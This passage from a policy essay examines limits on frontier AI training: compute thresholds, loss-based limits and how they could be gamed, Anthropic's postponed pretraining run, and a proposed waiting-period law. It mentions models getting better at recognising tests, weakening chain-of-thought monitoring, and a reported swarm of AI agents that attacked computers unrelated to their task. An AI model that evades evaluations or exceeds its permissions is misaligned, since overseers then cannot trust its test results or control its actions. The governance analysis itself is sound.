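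Part of the explanation is that training is becoming more efficient. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining, then in a little over two years, matching the abilities of a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25, which is below even the EU threshold.

This objection is weaker if the threshold is meant to catch the first model with a dangerous ability. That model will probably come from a developer with a large budget, and once evaluators have found the ability, they know what to test for in smaller models. Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should rise over time, to cover only the newest frontier models, or fall, to keep up with abilities as they spread, and a single threshold can't do both.

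Hooker's point about post-training and inference is harder to answer. Longer reasoning during inference, when someone is using the model, can improve its answers without adding to its training compute. So even the first model with a dangerous ability could be below the threshold. A model trained on a larger model's answers could also be below it.

Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or also covering models with abilities similar to those above the threshold, as some versions of the vetoed bill did. Counting reinforcement learning is straightforward, and California does it. Inference is harder to count because the compute used for each answer depends on the user and may change after release. The clause on similar abilities, which Transformer concedes is "a bit of a fudge", would close most of the gap, but someone would have to test the smaller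 models to find out whether it applied, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

Some critics also fear that developers will hide large training runs by spreading them over many sites. According to Transformer, a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to risk lying to a government about it.

Hooker proposed adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk. Existing laws allow some adjustment. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and from 2027 a California agency must review the state's definitions every year and recommend updates.

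Any such threshold is open to dispute. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the company, repeats an unattributed claim that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, although today's frontier models are trained with about 10^27 FLOP. Under the assumptions in the example above, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $21 million, so that threshold would cover many companies outside the leading group but few small startups.

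### Pachocki's proposal for limits based on loss

When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, Pachocki used them to argue that developers should agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to exceed a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. They would then move to a higher limit with its own milestone.

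His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expects the main current methods of checking alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising tests. AI may speed up both pretraining and safety research, but he thinks safety research is unlikely to keep up.

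A compute limit restricts how much computation a developer can use to train a model, while a loss limit restricts how low the model's loss can go. If one developer needs only half as much compute as another to reach the same loss, it could build a more capable model under a compute limit, but a loss limit would stop both at the same loss. This difference matters if AI begins to discover ways to train with much less compute, which is Pachocki's main worry. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason, though he isn't sure it is the right measure for slowing development.

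Developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but they can only forecast its loss. They can measure the loss at any point during training, so they could in principle stop as soon as the model reached the loss limit. If a new method lowered the loss faster than expected, these measurements would matter more than the forecast.

The most serious gap is post-training, because a developer at the limit could keep improving the same base model with reinforcement learning. If Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart correctly, a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the company's progress up to GPT-5.2. Pachocki's "other measurements" might cover post-training, but he doesn't say what they would be.

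### Comparing and checking the loss

A shared limit also needs a shared way to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If Anthropic's tokeniser produced 25% more tokens from the same text, an Anthropic model that predicted the text as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.80 would have a loss of 0.64. It would appear to have passed the range of 0.68 to 0.7, where Pachocki expects new abilities, though it predicted text no better than the OpenAI model.

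Three OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that correcting for tokenisers would be easy. They are right about the correction, since measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of the problem. Choosing the test text is harder, because developers could train on a public text, deliberately or by accident, and a secret one needs someone to keep it and run the tests.

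Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could easily game the measure by raising a model's perplexity while keeping almost all of its useful ability. For example, they could mix the model's predictions with 10% random guessing across the whole vocabulary. This would raise a loss of 0.68 to about 0.78, but the model would still rank the possible next tokens in the same order. The developer could later remove the guessing to recover the original model. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but considers the loss of a pretrained model harder to game than most alternatives.

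An inspector with access to the model could probably catch such a trick, but Pachocki's proposal names no inspector. It also sets no first limit, even in the range where he expects new abilities. Companies have nothing to comply with until there is agreement on a limit, a test text and who will check the results.

Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or make developers wait before they use new models. He argues that under a limit on finished models, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, which China could steal, abruptly ending the slowdown. He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

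*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that loss doesn't show what a model will do when it can act on a computer, and proposes testing whether the model completes tasks and stays within its permissions in an isolated environment. Such tests are more informative about risk than loss is, but they require a trained model and someone who knows which behaviour to look for. They could complement a limit on training, but they can't replace it for abilities nobody has thought to test.

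Others welcomed the proposal. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and Ajeya Cotra of METR described perplexity as a natural measure to track and limit. Microsoft promised to report its own progress on a common test text, though the promise does not require it to stop at any particular loss.

Mowshowitz considers the measure useful despite its flaws. He would start by comparing successive models from the same developer, which avoids most of the problems with tokenisers and test texts. He adds that Anthropic has said it prefers tests of ability but hasn't named a specific alternative. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit. Open-weight developers would have particular reason to hesitate, since a limit would keep them from catching up with a closed model that had already passed it.

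### Anthropic's postponed training run

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had argued for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He now saw a use for extra time that he hadn't seen in 2023, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

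The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), reports what Anthropic has done since and outlines a law. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. It delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its parameters. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait longer if necessary.

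Outsiders can't easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a postponement of more than a month. This makes the delay more believable, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. However, according to the same filing, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's call for a slower pace "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

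The delay also applied only to the next model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month pretraining was originally supposed to start. A company can keep selling its finished models while it postpones a new one, so a short delay in training costs it less than a delay in release.

### Why a belief in scaling shifts attention to training

A developer can use a model internally even if it never releases it. If training gave the model a dangerous ability, someone could steal the parameters, or the model could misbehave in internal tests or help build a more capable successor. Some of these risks arise before the developer decides whether to release the model.

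A developer can reasonably wait and test a new model before release if it expects the model to be much like the last. But if it expects scaling to bring abilities that nobody can predict, it has reason to secure the parameters and prepare the monitoring before training starts. Anthropic's delay follows this reasoning, since it gave the company time to improve protection before there was a new model to steal.

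Delaying pretraining is more useful if most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, because the start of a new run is then the natural time to stop and check. If post-training adds most of them, a developer could create a dangerous model from one it already has, and delaying only pretraining would not prevent that.

Anthropic's second measure partly addresses this. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that safety research can be hard to distinguish from capabilities research.

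Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers continue working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These estimates depend on the forecast, but both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped a slowdown might bring.

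### Powers to block training

Amodei's proposed law has five parts. The first would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Under the second, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model. Under the third, independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The fourth is the waiting period. The fifth would let a government agency set capability thresholds and the safety measures a model needs to exceed each one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that regulators could block the training or use of a model that lacked those measures.

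Under this proposal, an agency could stop a model because its safeguards were inadequate for its level of ability, even if the model posed no immediate danger. That goes much further than the laws in Europe, California and New York. According to Hot Air, Amodei prefers this approach to a limit on compute.

Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's CEO asks for too much or too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Hot Air makes the opposite complaint, that the proposed law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones and would give power to evaluators with close ties to Anthropic. Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to follow rules it has already adopted, but that doesn't make the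 rules wrong.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the direction but doubts that reports and audits would have much force. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy, and he expects less careful companies to do the minimum. He also finds that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

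Capability thresholds are also harder to apply before training than compute thresholds, because nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained. An agency would have to judge from the previous model or a forecast. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints that Amodei suggested in September. Once a model reached a set level of ability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. Checks during training would detect known abilities as they developed, but for an ability that nobody had thought to test, the agency would need some other reason to look more closely, such as an unusually large amount of compute or an unexpected fall in loss.
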